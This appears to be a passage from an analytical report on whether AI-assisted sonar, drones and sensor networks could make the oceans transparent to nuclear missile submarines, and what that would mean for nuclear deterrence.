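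Searchers could also avoid having to scan a vast ocean by following a submarine from its home port, which the Hoover Institution describes as the easiest way to track one. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* envisages thousands of uncrewed vessels that could shadow submarines, including those carrying nuclear missiles. Vice-Admiral Angus Topshee, who commands the Royal Canadian Navy, warned of a likely future in which the oceans become "effectively transparent", according to the Australian Naval Institute's *UK responds to Canadian submarine warning*.

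Today's drones would struggle to keep up with a nuclear submarine. By Horowitz's figures, the American Orca, a 26-metre uncrewed submarine, travels at 15 km/h. A nuclear submarine travelling at 20 knots (37 km/h) would pull 22 km ahead in an hour, though it would also make more noise. Horowitz gives a claimed speed of 37 km/h for a 40-metre Chinese design, two versions of which were being tested in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. If that speed is real, a drone might follow for a while, but it would be noisy and expensive.

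### The argument that they will stay hidden

Predictions of transparent oceans are not new. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes "transparent oceans anxiety" in the arms-control literature of the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that nobody can fully disprove a fear of some future invention. In 2015 CSBA, a Washington think tank, warned that new detection methods that did not rely on submarines' noise might make crewed operations far riskier. Premature forecasts in the past do not show that the next one is wrong, but they are a reason to ask what has changed.

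Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, answered that question for each technology. Of those in the debate, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and Sanchez calls the advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez's abstract for a talk at MIT, gives the reasons. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. The abstract's judgment of AI is based on unclassified work, so a secret system could be better. But Sanchez and Bradbury's group disagree even about the coming decades, and Sanchez has the advantage of six more years of evidence and of estimating what each type of sensor could physically do.

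Much of the disagreement depends on how far away a sensor can detect a submarine. The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* recounts a calculation by Roger Speed, a consultant to the US Navy during the Cold War. He found that Soviet ships towing strings of hydrophones could search the patrol area of American missile submarines in two days or less if they could detect one at 50 nautical miles. A ship sweeps a strip twice as wide as its detection range, so at 5 nautical miles the same search would take 20 days. In that time, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel 2,400 nautical miles, perhaps into water the ships had already searched.

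Patrol areas are also enormous. According to Stefanick (2025), American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres. To watch just 10 million with sonobuoys, each able to detect a submarine at a generous 10 km, a navy would need about 32,000 buoys, even without overlaps. They last at most eight hours, so the navy would drop about 95,000 a day, and at eight feeds per crew it would need nearly 4,000 crews in the air at all times. At one decision per buoy every five seconds and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the network would also raise about 550,000 false alerts a day.

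False alarms weaken the argument that many cheap sensors would make submarines easier to find. A hundred sensors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, will raise at least one 63 per cent of the time. Their chances of detecting a submarine aren't independent, because all hundred hydrophones may miss one that is quieter than the sea around it.

A network also has to deliver its data. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound takes 100 seconds to travel 150 km and carries little information. Bruce Jones and David Victor concluded in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they expect undersea advantage to depend more on stealth than on connectivity. Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits how far, how fast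 and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone. These limits are a strong objection to swarms of drones far out at sea, but a weaker one to sensors on seabed cables. Cables can send large amounts of data ashore, but only from places where a navy has been able to lay them.

In a 2019 article that NOSI's *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (2019) summarises, Owen Cote, a specialist in submarine warfare, argued that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. A witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once layered several sensors over a small area of coastal water and could see everything down to the seabed, but that this was impossible across a whole ocean. The South China Sea could therefore become very dangerous for submarines while the middle of the Pacific remains a good place to hide.

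### How submarines can respond

Submarine designers can make the next boats quieter. The US Navy's Columbia class, which will replace its current missile submarines, uses an electric motor instead of noisy mechanical gears (Defense One, 2020). This could also make the boats harder to recognise, because without gears the tones of the turbine and the propeller don't have to stay in a fixed ratio.

Warming oceans may help submarines avoid detection. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) used simulations to estimate how warming affects acoustic detection in the North Atlantic and the Western Pacific, and found that detection range is shrinking in most areas. Warmer surface water bends sound down into the cooler layers below, so less of it reaches a distant sensor, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*. Better software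 may have to make up for that loss before it improves detection overall.

Decoys are losing some of their value, at least in theory. Chinese researchers working on an AI-guided torpedo trained a network on artificial decoy sounds, according to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025). Detection rates against the most sophisticated decoys rose from 61.3 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The remaining errors would still give a submarine a useful chance of escaping, and its designers can change the decoys after learning how the classifier works. A crew might also try to mislead the people who retrain the classifier.

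The most direct response is to attack the sensors. Sullivan (2026) writes that China has at least five models of extra-large underwater drone in service or in development, and intends to use them to degrade American submarines and undersea surveillance. American submarines could likewise attack a Chinese sensor network. Before a war, however, cutting a cable or destroying a buoy would itself be a hostile act, so an attacker's sensors could still be intact when it launched a surprise first strike. Drones can also reduce the risk to submarines. At RIMPAC, the US submarine force planned to use them for surveillance so that crewed boats could operate more stealthily, according to Seapower's *RIMPAC 26* (2026).

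### Why missile submarines have to survive

Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry nuclear weapons and stay hidden on patrol so that they can survive a first strike. A country that destroyed its enemy's missile silos, bombers and command posts would still face retaliation from the submarines, so it has little reason to attack. If it believed it could find and sink them all, it would be less deterred.

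An attacker would have to sink the submarines at nearly the same time, because the loss of one would warn the rest. The next table gives the probability of destroying every submarine at sea if each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of finding and sinking each submarine | 1 at sea | 4 at sea | 10 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |

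Even if the Chinese figure of 95 per cent held everywhere, an attacker facing ten submarines would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one, which could launch many warheads. This calculation assumes that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others. That probably makes it too reassuring for the defender, because a method that finds one quiet boat is likely to work on others of the same class.

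One unlucky detection is a much greater worry for a small fleet with a single missile submarine on patrol than for a navy with ten at sea. DW counts 14 missile submarines in the American fleet, about 16 in Russia's, at least seven in China's and four each in the British and French fleets. Only some are at sea at once. The others are exposed in port however quiet they are, and *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy is looking for better ways to protect them and the shore installations that support them.

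Fear of detection could do harm before anyone can reliably find submarines. Asia Times describes a "use-it-or-lose-it" danger in which China's leaders might launch first if they thought American forces were about to sink their missile submarines. A less drastic response would be to build more submarines or keep them in defended waters near home. A simulation could prompt any of these reactions even if its 95 per cent result is never matched at sea.

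### From guarding a fleet to searching an ocean

The RIMPAC flights belong to a different kind of hunt, in which the helicopter protects a fleet. Peck reported that Lockheed Martin wrote of widening the "protective ring around high-value assets", meaning ships such as aircraft carriers. An attack submarine usually has to approach the fleet to threaten it, so the helicopter can wait nearby. A ring 50 km in radius encloses about 7,900 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the 10 million in the example above. A missile submarine can stay thousands of kilometres from any fleet and still reach its targets.

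Software like SensorMAX could threaten missile submarines only if a navy first got its sensors close to them, most likely in narrow passages. FPRI's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes British plans for a network of sensors on the surface, underwater and in the air, with particular attention to the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Russian submarines from Arctic bases pass through that gap to reach the open Atlantic. A classifier on such a network could narrow the search enough for a helicopter or patrol aircraft to manage.

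The classifier would have to work on sensors very different from the buoys off Hawaii, which Lockheed Martin has yet to demonstrate. It would also have to tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine, and preferably one boat from another, so that the navy could count them. The best public results for identifying individual merchant ships are far too weak for that. The navy would then have to track each boat for weeks, possibly in waters where the other side could shoot down a helicopter. Some missile submarines need never pass through a chokepoint. Regehr's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* calls the Arctic the main home of Russia's missile submarines, and Asia Times reports that Chinese missiles launched from the South China Sea could reach the American mainland.

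Better recognition might make one kind of nuclear crisis less likely. In a conventional war, a helicopter crew protecting a fleet could mistake a missile submarine for an attack submarine and sink it, and the country that lost it might think a disarming strike had begun. A classifier that reliably distinguished the two would give the crew a reason to hold fire. But to train it, the Navy would need recordings of missile submarines, which would also help anyone who wanted to hunt them.
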